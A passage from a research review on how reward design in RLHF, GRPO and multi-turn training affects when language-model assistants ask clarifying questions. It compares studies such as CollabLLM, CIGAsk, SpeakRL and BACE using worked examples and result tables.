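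REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which causes its own version of the first obstacle. Suppose the programmer wants the old data deleted only if the project is finished and her co-author no longer needs the files. These conditions are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true. Deleting is worth +10 if both are true and −20 otherwise. Even after learning that the project is finished, the assistant should not delete the data, because the expected reward is −5. If it looks only one question ahead, it will therefore assign no value to asking about the project and stop there. Asking about the project, and then about the co-author if the project is finished, would bring an expected reward of 2.5 before any penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the average penalty would be 0.75.

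### What the learning guarantees cover

Neither AssistanceZero nor REVOIR has a proof that it finds the best assistant. In July 2026 Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved guarantees for a simpler game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference only she can see and takes one action from a finite list. The assistant sees her action and takes its own, and both receive the same reward. Her preference may change between rounds, but not in response to earlier play.

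The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. They prove that the pair can learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of that benchmark, using computation that stays manageable as the game grows. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below that level grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a new policy for the assistant, the bound grows only as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

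The proof requires the person to follow a particular algorithm that rarely changes her policy. The assistant can use any learner with the best possible "tracking regret", meaning that it keeps up with the best response even when that response occasionally changes. One example is Fixed-Share, an established method that shifts weight toward actions that have done well but keeps some weight on the others. The assistant runs a separate copy of the learner for each of the person's possible actions.

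This assistant needs only its available actions and the reward it received. It holds no belief about her preferences, so separate modelling is unnecessary in this game. This favors learning directly from reward, but the point does not extend to PPO or GRPO on a large network, which have no such tracking guarantee. The game also leaves out the decision whether to ask, because she acts first and each round ends after the assistant acts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions about one fixed preference to future work.

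A 63 percent guarantee would also be too weak to settle whether an assistant should ask. In the first folder example, asking averaged 9 and deleting only the temporary files averaged 6.4. On the 0-to-1 scale the theorem requires, these averages become 0.98 and 0.94. An assistant that never asked would still get well over 63 percent of the best score.

### What pretrained models start with

The strongest reply to the Minecraft evidence is that language models start with knowledge those agents lacked. The PPO assistant had to learn during its training games what houses look like, what a person's moves imply about the house she wants, and how to help. A pretrained language model already has some grasp of what "clean up" might mean and what "keep the data" rules out. In the toy calculation, it would heed most answers from the start. If it heeds 90 percent of them, asking is worth 5.4 and deleting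 at once is worth 1, so the average update favors asking from the beginning of training. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves note that pretraining supplies useful representations and the ability to predict what people do, and their proposal for language models begins after pretraining.

REVOIR's results partly support this reply. Language models with no special training produced the readings, the simulated answers and the scores, so they already had much of the necessary knowledge. Yet under ordinary prompting the same models often asked too much or too little. Pretraining had not taught them to use what they knew about users when deciding whether to ask, so hidden-goal training would have to teach them this.

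Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a form of pretraining in Minecraft. They trained a network to predict a builder's moves from 10,000 simulated building sessions, without showing it the goal blueprints. The network built 2.3 percent of the house when used directly as an assistant and 2.9 percent after fine-tuning on an expert's assistance. AssistanceZero built 26.0 percent in the same test, so knowledge of what people build was not enough to make a good assistant. However, none of their PPO variations started from this pretrained network, which would have been the closest parallel to how companies train language models.

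Pretraining helps less with noise, because deleting the files without asking still earns either 10 or −20, however well the model understands her words. Conversations are at least much shorter than Minecraft games, which ran for up to 1,500 steps.

Modelling uncertainty separately also takes more computation at run time. On Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per question at its smallest budget, four times as many as ReAct. Designers could avoid repeating the calculation in every conversation by running it during training and having the policy imitate its choices, as AssistanceZero's policy head imitates its search. The model would then already sample some well-timed questions when policy-gradient training begins.

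## Whether standard training rewards asking

Training can fail to find a good policy for asking if the reward is noisy or the model ignores the answers it gets. More basically, the reward may never have favored asking. If a company trains a model with a reward that violates the premises of the theorems about assistance games, and the model seldom asks, its behavior is not evidence against the theorems. It also doesn't show that policy-gradient training would fail to teach asking under a better reward.

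A low rate of asking is not clear evidence of a fault. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns in logs of real chats, the same rate as human assistants in a comparison dataset. A stronger sign of trouble was that users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with language models, compared with 3 percent with human assistants, though the tasks in the two sets of conversations differed somewhat.

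Rewards in training can come from ratings of single replies, automatic checks on fully specified tasks, or the outcome of a whole conversation with a hidden goal. The table compares these three sources with four of the theorems' five premises. The fifth premise, that the policy is optimal, depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

| Premise | Ratings of single replies | Checks on fully specified tasks | Outcome of a conversation with a hidden goal |
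|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and person share one reward | Fails: a rater judges the reply before it has had any effect | Holds if the check matches the request | Holds if the scorer knows the goal |
| The prior is right | Holds only if raters read requests as users mean them | Trivial: the prompt states the goal | Holds if goals come up as often as among real users |
| The person is informative | Fails: nobody answers | Fails: nobody answers | Holds as far as the simulated user resembles a real one |
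| The question is cheap | Fails: it uses up the only reply that counts | Fails: it forfeits the whole reward | Depends on the penalty the designer sets |

### Ratings of single replies

In the earlier example, 70 percent of programmers want the batch of old files deleted. Deleting it without asking is worth 1 on average, and asking first is worth 6 after a penalty of 1. Suppose raters compare two replies to the request, one that deletes the batch and one that asks first. The folder isn't theirs, so each rater settles on one reading of the request. The 70 percent who assume the programmer wants the batch deleted think the question is needless and prefer the deletion. The other 30 percent prefer the question.

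The deletion therefore wins 70 percent of the comparisons, although it is worth far less. A standard reward model converts this win rate into a score lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The comparisons record which reply won but not by how much, so the data omit the loss of 20 from an unwanted deletion. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the lead. If RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, then after full optimisation a model that began by asking half the time would ask about once in 4,800 conversations.

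This result depends on raters treating their own reading as the only one. If more than about 29 percent of the majority noticed that another programmer might want the files and chose the question for that reason, the question would win. Careful instructions to raters could therefore change the result without changing the algorithm.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues formalise the difference between the best chatbot and what RLHF optimises. The best chatbot maximises the average of U(goal, whole conversation) over real users, while RLHF maximises the average of U(goal, request, one reply) over users as the raters imagine them. RLHF therefore differs both in judging single replies and in relying on imagined users, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. If 97 percent of raters but only 70 percent of users wanted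 the old files deleted, a question would seem to add only 0.6 even when the raters judged whole conversations, so a penalty of 1 for asking would still make guessing look better.

Users often leave part of their goal unstated. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, and found that more than 23 percent lacked something important for a good answer. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly.

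The measured effect of preference training on question-asking is less clear. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had models write the supporter's next message in emotional-support conversations. They fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on example chats, then trained it further with DPO on synthetic preferences. The share of messages with follow-up questions, which invite the person to say more, fell from 20 to 16 percent. The share with clarifying questions, which check what the person meant, rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Human supporters asked clarifying questions in about 3 percent of messages.

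The timing of the questions changed more clearly. As DPO continued, the model agreed less and less with human supporters about when to ask either kind. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama models that others had trained on human feedback. After PPO, the rate of questions and acknowledgements such as "I see" fell by an average of 7 percent, and agreement with people about when to use them fell by 39 percent. In the synthetic preference data, 13.8 percent of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of rejected ones. This fits the rater example, but the figures cover every kind of question, including any that were rightly rejected.

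### Checks on fully specified tasks

When a prompt gives the whole problem and a program tests the answer, asking the user a question has no value. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a coding problem under GRPO. Five pass the tests, two fail and one asks a question. The mean reward is 0.625, so the question has an advantage of −0.625, the same as the two failed replies. Training is right to discourage the question, because the best assistant in the assistance game for this task also never asks.

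It is hard to predict from such training how the model will handle an unclear request, because an assistant that weighs the value of every question would get no more reward on these tasks than one that never asks. If the model later guesses what a programmer meant, it is generalising from problems where the request was already clear.

The harm is more direct when a prompt is supposed to be complete but omits something the tests check. A guess that is right 5 percent of the time earns an average reward of 0.05 and a question earns nothing, so training favors guessing. If every sampled reply scores zero, GRPO makes no update.

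*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other first asked about the user's preferences. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero when the result was checked, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. A reward based on the rest of the conversation strongly favored the question. Wu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it shows the mechanism but not how often it matters.

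### Judging a question after the answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, kept preference training but changed when the judgment happens. In their scheme, annotators answer the model's question, see what it does next, and only then judge. The researchers simulated the annotators. They took short factual questions for which several people had recorded different correct answers, and treated each answer as belonging to a user with a different meaning in mind. The steps were:

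1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user for each meaning replies to each question.
3. A second model answers the original question in light of that reply.
4. Each response scores the share of users who got the answer they expected, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs ranked by these scores. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with an existing reward model built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 for how well the system's answers matched the users' expected answers, on 1,960 test questions.

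| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then DPO with the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then DPO on what followed the answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on what followed | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging after the answer gained 4 to 6 points over the single-reply reward model. Every system in that comparison always asked, so the gain shows that single-reply ratings are poor at picking out useful questions, not that they discourage asking. Evidence on whether they discourage asking comes from the systems that could choose. These asked about 12, 40 and 43 percent of the time before DPO, and 56, 57 and 61 percent afterwards.

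With Llama 2, the system that could choose whether to ask scored 53.7 percent at matching human labels of which questions were ambiguous, barely above chance at 52.1. It did better at recognizing when a direct answer would be correct and sufficient, at 61.9 percent against 55.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it asked more often when asking was useful and avoided questions whose answers it could not use. If so, its choices depended more on how useful a question would be than on how ambiguous the wording was, as the theory recommends.

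One result suggests that the simulated users were too helpful. Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, even though those questions had only one meaning. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, and its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers discarded any that stated the answer. A real person who asks a factual question usually cannot give such hints.

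The result also depends on the scoring rule. In the file example, asking satisfies every user and guessing satisfies 70 percent, so asking wins. If each user instead voted for the better conversation, and preferred the shorter one when both ended well, the 70 percent who wanted the deletion would vote for the guess, and it would win again. Counting satisfied users avoids this but favors asking too much, because any increase in their number, however small, justifies a question. If 99 percent of users wanted the deletion, asking would still win by 100 to 99, although deleting at once is worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9 after the penalty.

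### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM comes closer to hidden-goal training, and one of its versions uses PPO. For each reply the assistant might give, the program plays out the next few turns with a simulated user and averages the reward of the resulting conversations:

reward = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + engagement score

The task score compares the final product with a reference for the hidden goal, and λ sets the penalty for text that the user has to read and write.

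Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to help simulated users write documents, write code and solve math problems. They scored each document by its similarity to a target article.

| Model | Document similarity | Code passing tests | Correct mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Starting model, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained by imitation of high-reward conversations | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
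| Imitation, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO with new conversations during training | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

PPO improved on imitation in two of the three tasks. However, its reward included an engagement score, which a language-model judge gave for qualities such as interactivity, whether or not the interaction helped. The assistant was therefore rewarded for asking questions even when the user may not have wanted them. Because the best version's large gains in rated interactivity partly reflect this direct reward, the task scores are better evidence that the conversations improved.

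On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the model trained on programming asked for clarification 53 percent of the time, up from 16 percent for the starting model. It also asked for clarification on 28 percent of the unambiguous questions, up from 10 percent. Training made the model more selective in absolute terms, widening the gap between the two rates from 7 points to 25, but it also led to many more unnecessary questions.

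In the user study, 201 people wrote a document with the starting model, the prompted version or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM, and people took 10.4 percent less time than with the starting model and 15.6 percent less than with the prompted one. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so a question lengthened the conversation less than it would have if people could leave after one good reply. The study also did not test the same model trained on ratings of single replies, so it cannot isolate the effect of the multi-turn reward.

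User satisfaction would be a risky reward by itself. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, and some of its recommendations broke constraints they had stated. Clarifying questions made people more satisfied, but people also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They missed faults more often when the questions had covered the part of the decision where the fault lay. A model trained on such ratings could earn reward for questions that merely made it seem attentive, although scoring its recommendations against the hidden goal would still catch the errors.

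Success by itself is also insufficient, since it doesn't account for how many questions the model asks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) is a benchmark that deducts reward for each turn. On it, a reasoning model called K2-Think V2 worked out what the user meant fairly often but took so many turns that its total reward was strongly negative. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible reward, so OpenAI's training of it, whatever that involved, did not prevent good performance on this task.

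### What developers disclose

Some developers now say they train models to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that it constructs ambiguous scenarios and reinforces Claude's choice to pause instead of assuming. As described, this training rewards the pause itself. *SpeakRL* (2025) similarly rewards asking, using a judge to score the quality of a model's questions. An assistant trained this way could learn to ask without any reward for what it does with the answer.

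Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and offers this as an indication of the training's effect. But this compares two kinds of task under one trained model. Measuring the effect of training would require comparing models with and without it on the same tasks. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the numbers. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Only 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

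OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under the Spec, an assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask when appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the intended behavior but not how models are trained to produce it. It also acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, which is close to Shah's objection. OpenAI's published compliance tests cover text-only interactions and do not yet include agentic settings, where an assistant could delete the files.

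These statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to apply the theorems. Neither company says how much of its training consists of conversations with a hidden goal, who plays the user, whether the scorer knows the goal, or how heavily questions are penalized. Reinforcement learning on coding problems could discourage asking while a smaller set of ambiguous scenarios encourages it, and an outsider could not tell from the final rate of asking how much each contributed. Even general descriptions of current behavior differ. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) calls clarifying questions scarce in practice, while Zheng and colleagues write that assistants increasingly ask them.

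Researchers can avoid the problem by training copies of one open model on the same requests with different rewards. Wu and colleagues did part of this for document writing, and found that rewarding a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation produced better documents and more interactive conversations than rewarding only the immediate reply. To test asking directly, researchers would also train a copy only on fully specified tasks, remove the engagement score, and count how many of each copy's questions were worth asking.

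## What language models learn when they are rewarded for asking

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used GRPO to train copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the same requests with different rewards. A copy rewarded only for its final answer asked a question on about 9 percent of ambiguous requests, while a copy also rewarded for asking did so on 87 percent. The second copy may have learned which questions are useful, or it may only have learned to ask when a request resembled those where asking had been rewarded.

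### One model under four rewards

The requests came from PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial documents that the steerable-policy researchers also used. In one, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model receives the table but not the year the user means. GPT-4o played the user. It was given the year and instructed to answer only the point asked, never to state a figure, and to push back when a question was vague.

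The full reward, called CIGAsk, has three parts:

- The outcome part scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one.
- The information-gain part scores each question as log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply). A frozen copy of the starting model supplies both probabilities, and the result has a weight of 0.3.
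- The bonus depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 if it asks and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it loses 0.3 if it asks and gains nothing if it doesn't.

In the carryforward example, an untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. Information gain is meant to reward questions like the trained model's over requests for "more context".

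| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (out of 100) | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| Outcome and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that information gain alone produces useful but rare questions, and that the bonus alone produces more questions, but less helpful ones. The bonus clearly accounts for most of the increase in asking. The evidence on usefulness is weaker because each model chose when to ask, so the last column covers different requests in each row. The model without the bonus also had about twice the rate of failed questions. It sometimes wrote the user's reply itself, or restated the request without asking anything.

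A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gives a cleaner comparison. Two versions received the bonus and learned to ask about equally often, but the one without information gain scored close to zero on the answers it gave after asking. It had learned to ask without learning to use the exchange, a clear case of an asking habit.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the answer scores look noisy. With information gain included, bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave scores of 73.6, 70.2, 79.5 and 70.3. Differences of a few points between rows of the table may therefore mean little. The difference between asking on 17 percent and 87 percent of ambiguous requests is much harder to attribute to chance.

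The outcome reward had no penalty for questions, so the best policy would have asked whenever the reply improved the answer. The model probably asked rarely under this reward because it had few questions to reinforce, not because asking was a bad policy. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions, yet in tests it never asked. GRPO sampled five conversations per request. If a model asks in 2 percent of its samples, about 90 percent of these groups of five contain no question.

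The bonus also has a strong effect on the few groups that do contain a question. Suppose that one of five conversations about an ambiguous request includes a question, and all five final answers score the same. Under the outcome reward alone, the group produces no update. Adding the bonus gives the conversation with the question an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. These advantages are the same whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.3, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. This may be why a bonus of only 0.1 was enough to make the model ask on 68 percent of ambiguous requests.

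### How paying for questions can teach a habit

Under an outcome reward, asking a question increases the model's reward only if the model does better with the reply than without it. In the folder example, asking after the clear request "delete the caches, keep all data" earns 9 points, while acting immediately earns 10. If the designer adds 2 points for every question, asking earns 11, and asking a second pointless question raises the total to 12.

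If asking a question incurs a penalty of c and earns a bonus of B, the best policy asks whenever the value of the question is greater than c − B. When B exceeds c, this policy asks even if the reply can't change anything. The model has a reason to use the reply only if the outcome is also rewarded.

CIGAsk avoids the simplest form of this problem by penalizing questions on clear requests. But its bonus depends on the annotators' label, not on the value of the question. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a request being labeled "ambiguous". Asking then has an expected bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), and answering directly has −0.3p. Asking has the higher expected bonus whenever p is above one third. This cutoff is the same however harmful a wrong guess would be and however busy the user is.

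If the programmer had already moved the old data to another disk, an annotator who judged only her words would still label her request ambiguous. The bonus would then reward the assistant for asking a question whose answer couldn't change which files it deletes.

Information gain is closer to the value of a question. After the remark about the full disk, the assistant's belief is split 40 to 60 between the two readings. If the frozen model's probabilities match that belief and the reply settles the matter, the average gain is

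0.4 × ln(1/0.4) + 0.6 × ln(1/0.6) = 0.67

The information gain falls to zero once the data is on another disk, because the correct action is then the same under both readings. But it would stay at 0.67 if the loss from a wrong deletion fell from 50 points to 1, because it measures only how much a reply reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, not how much a mistake matters.

Information gain also depends on which model scores the questions. When Li and colleagues scored them with the changing probabilities of the model in training instead of the frozen copy, the model asked questions about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests. Its answers after asking scored 35.9.

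Even so, a bonus can help when a model almost never asks. A designer could reward questions early in training, then remove the bonus and let the outcome and a penalty determine how often the model asks. If it kept asking useful questions and dropped the others, that would be better evidence than a high rate of asking while the bonus was in place.

### Outcome rewards with a price on each question

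In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) used a reward with no bonus for asking. A customer in a simulated shop refers to an object with a phrase such as "that one", and the model has to work out which of the listed objects she means. It can name an object or ask about an attribute such as brand, price or position, up to a maximum of three questions. A script answers every valid question correctly. Naming the right object adds 1 to the reward, naming a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

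Without training or instructions, Qwen2.5-7B asked questions on 52 percent of the test episodes that didn't need one and failed to ask on 74 percent of those that did. It earned 0.486 on average, less than the 0.584 it earned when told never to ask. On a separate set of episodes, 368 of its first replies counted as questions, but only six asked which object the customer meant. Most were offers to do something, such as put an item in her cart.

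The researchers first trained the model to imitate an oracle, a program that knows the right object and asks about whichever attribute best narrows the list. They then compared three ways of continuing from that model by reinforcement learning:

- GRPO sampled four whole conversations per episode and gave every message in a conversation the same advantage.
- ArCHer trained a second network, a critic, to estimate the value of whole messages. In this version, the critic also chose between asking and answering.
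- BACE, the paper's own method, froze the language model and trained only a small component that chose between a question and an answer the model had written. A separate program kept a list of the objects that the replies had not ruled out, and the component received features computed from this list.

The table shows how often each method asked exactly as many questions as the oracle. The reinforcement-learning figures are averages over five runs.

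| Questions needed | Episodes | Imitation only | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 184 | 89.1% | 70.2% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 or more | 48 | 66.7% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 83.3% |
| Average reward, all 2,483 episodes | | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |

None of the four asked any questions in the 1,701 episodes that required none, but that was easy because those episodes listed only one object. Deciding when to stop asking was harder. In one episode with eight objects, a GRPO run and an ArCHer run each asked about brand, then about position, and then guessed with two objects left. Both should have asked again, because a guess between two objects earns 0 on average, while a question that identifies the right object earns 0.9 after the penalty for asking.

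Only one run, trained with GRPO, settled on asking a single question regardless of how many the episode needed. After about 8,000 training episodes, it stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question on 84 percent of the episodes that needed more. The other four GRPO runs averaged about 0.937, almost the same as imitation. The ArCHer runs erred differently, usually stopping one question short but still asking more than once on many episodes. GRPO's results on the separate set of episodes conflict with this account, implying that one of its five runs never asked at all, so it is unclear how the unstable run ended.

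The GRPO run that settled on asking one question still earned 0.881, only 0.057 less than the imitation model, because just 9 percent of episodes needed a second question. This fits Nayebi's point that a policy can lose little reward by ignoring a distinction that training rarely tests. Each GRPO run also made only 38 to 66 optimiser steps, since groups with equal rewards produce no updates, while BACE's component made about 28,000. The comparison therefore shows only that this GRPO setup didn't improve on a good starting model, and policy gradient might still be able to teach a model when to stop asking.

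More than 99 percent of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one object remained. The researchers also changed the belief directly by giving the component features computed as if the replies had ruled nothing out. In 218 of 272 decisions where only one object was left, the component switched from answering to asking again, so in this system the belief causes the asking. The result doesn't show that a language model forms such a belief itself, because a program supplied the belief and BACE learned values for the two choices instead of training the language model by policy gradient.

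Another outcome-based experiment, in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, varied the penalty for asking a question. The prompt stated how many points the model, Gemma 2 9B, would lose for a question and for each word of its answer. A second copy of the model played the user and was given the correct reading of the request. Answers scored from 0 to 100. During training, the penalty for a question was 0, 2 or 20 points, and the model could ask at most one. It could also give several answers to cover different readings.

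The training method, reinforced self-training, is related to policy gradient but simpler. The program sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all possible readings. It then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

After training, the model asked less often as the penalty for asking rose. This held for penalties it had not seen in training, where its rate of asking fell between its rates at the nearest penalties it had seen. Before training, with only a prompt, the same model's rate of asking did not depend on the penalty on PACIFIC, and on a set of trivia questions it asked more often when the penalty was higher.

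On PACIFIC, the trained steerable model asked on 43 percent of ambiguous requests and 21 percent of clear ones, averaged over the different penalties for asking. Li and colleagues later trained the same base model with CIGAsk and reported rates of 81 and 3 percent, which they describe as much stronger selectivity. The comparison is unfair to the steerable model because some of its questions carried a 20-point penalty. Before training, always asking raised the average score on ambiguous PACIFIC requests from 52 to 63. That gain is smaller than the 20-point penalty, so at that penalty it was usually right not to ask, even when the request was ambiguous.

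### Rewarding the question without the outcome

*SpeakRL* also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, which had to make travel and restaurant bookings for a user whose goal it couldn't see. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and judged the questions. One part of the reward was for marking the reasoning and the question in the required format, and the other was for the quality of the question. The model got no reward for completing the booking.

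The trained model still completed 46.2 percent of bookings, up from 25.6 percent before training, and its conversations fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Its questions must have helped, at least on bookings like those in training. The paper acknowledges that the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones. It also reports that early in training, the model often concluded in its written reasoning that nothing needed clarifying. Later, the model wrote about confirming the user's plans to avoid mix-ups. The paper interprets this change as deeper reasoning, but full reward required a question, so training would have favored reasoning that led to one whether or not the user's plans were unclear.

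In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO to help with professional writing tasks in 25 fields. Qwen received a document's purpose and the facts to put in it, but not the recommended procedure or the required format. A language model with access to the hidden text played the user. Each question earned 1 point if the answer drew on at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. Qwen could ask up to five questions, and GPT-4o then wrote the document.

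The documents met 65 percent of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with 50 percent when the untrained model asked the questions. Three annotators compared the trained model's questions with those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's 62 percent of the time and o3-mini's 20 percent. The annotators judged how well a question would stimulate a brainstorming session, not whether the assistant needed to ask it.

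As defined, this reward gives the model no reason to stop before its fifth question. A question earns another point even if its answer repeats a hidden sentence that an earlier answer revealed. Every training task hid something important, so always asking five questions would have worked well. The experiment therefore tested whether the model learned to choose good questions much more than whether it learned when to ask.

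In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that also processes images, to control a simulated household robot. For example, if a user asked for "the cup" in a home with several, the robot had to explore, find out which one she meant and bring it to her. A language model given the target answered yes or no to the robot's questions about an object's appearance, location or size. Another language model used information hidden from the robot to work out useful intermediate steps and sequences of questions, and online reinforcement learning rewarded the robot for following them.

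When the researchers rewarded only the intermediate steps of the task, the robot's performance was close to random. When they also rewarded questions, its success rate was 40.3 percentage points above the other methods in new scenes and 19.1 points above them on new kinds of task. Some of the new tasks had three or four similar objects where training had only two, so a fixed number of questions learned in training would not have been enough. But all the tasks contained an ambiguity, so the results don't show whether the robot would act on a clear request without asking questions.

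### Imitation and preference training on the same tasks

The results of supervised fine-tuning varied greatly with what the model imitated. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a model to imitate an oracle that made the right decision at every turn, and imitation alone almost matched their best method. The model learned whether to ask from only 150 episodes, but with that much training it was right 33 percent of the time on test episodes that needed several questions. With nearly 30,000 training episodes, its accuracy on those test episodes rose to 88 percent.

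Training models to imitate example conversations was less effective. In the booking task of *SpeakRL*, it raised success only from 25.6 to 28.8 percent. In the writing task of Huang and colleagues, it lowered the score from 50 to 46 percent, and similar training lowered GPT-4o's score from 51 to 47 percent. A model can copy the form of conversations that contain questions without learning which missing fact made each question useful.

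Preference training did better. In the booking task, DPO reached 45.7 percent, statistically indistinguishable from GRPO's 46.2 percent, so the large gain in that task didn't depend on policy gradient. But DPO's result is little evidence of what an outcome reward would teach, because the preferred conversations included clarifying questions and succeeded, while the rejected ones left the questions out and failed. In the writing task, DPO on questions from real meetings raised GPT-4o's score to 57 percent, but there was no policy-gradient version of GPT-4o to compare it with.

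### What the separating tests reveal

The table sets out what each training program hid, who answered and what it rewarded.

| Study | Hidden from the model | Who answered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Intended reading of a question | GPT-4o, given the reading | Answer, information gain and a bonus based on labels |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Object the customer meant | Script with exact answers | Correct object, minus 0.1 per question |
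| *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* | Intended reading of a question | Gemma 2 9B, given the reading | Answer, minus a price stated in the prompt |
| *SpeakRL* | Booking goal | Claude Sonnet 4, given the goal | Format and judged quality of the question |
| Huang and colleagues | Procedure and required format | Language model, given the hidden text | Any question that drew on the hidden text |
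| Ramrakhya and colleagues | Object to fetch | Language model answering yes or no | Intermediate steps and useful questions |

The best evidence that models respond to the price of asking comes from the steerable model, because neither a wording policy nor a one-question policy would ask less when the prompt states a higher price. However, a model could pass this test by combining a cue for vague wording with a general tendency to ask less at high prices. A stronger test would find, for each request, the price at which the model stops asking, and check whether that price is higher when the reply would be worth more.

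CIGAsk's model asked for clarification selectively, on 6 and 9 percent of the questions in two trivia sets it had not trained on. When someone asked who won an Oscar "this month", it asked which year they meant. But a wording policy could also use phrases like "this month" as a cue to ask. Separate results for the PACIFIC requests whose wording misleadingly suggests that a clarifying question is or isn't needed would show whether the model had learned more than a cue.

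The model's rates on PACIFIC also look less selective given that only 16 percent of the requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about six in ten of the model's questions would go to users whose requests were already clear, because it asks on 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. For the Gemma-based version of CIGAsk, the share would be only about one in six.

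Results from the shop can't distinguish a full calculation of a question's value from BACE's simpler rule of asking while more than one object remains. With two objects left, a question that identifies the right one is worth asking whenever the penalty for asking is below 1, and the penalty was always 0.1. Every wrong choice was also equally bad, so every ambiguity in the episodes mattered. An ambiguity wouldn't matter if, for example, a customer asked the price of "that jacket" and both jackets cost the same. The assistant could then answer immediately, even though its belief would still be split between two objects.

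### Users who always answer

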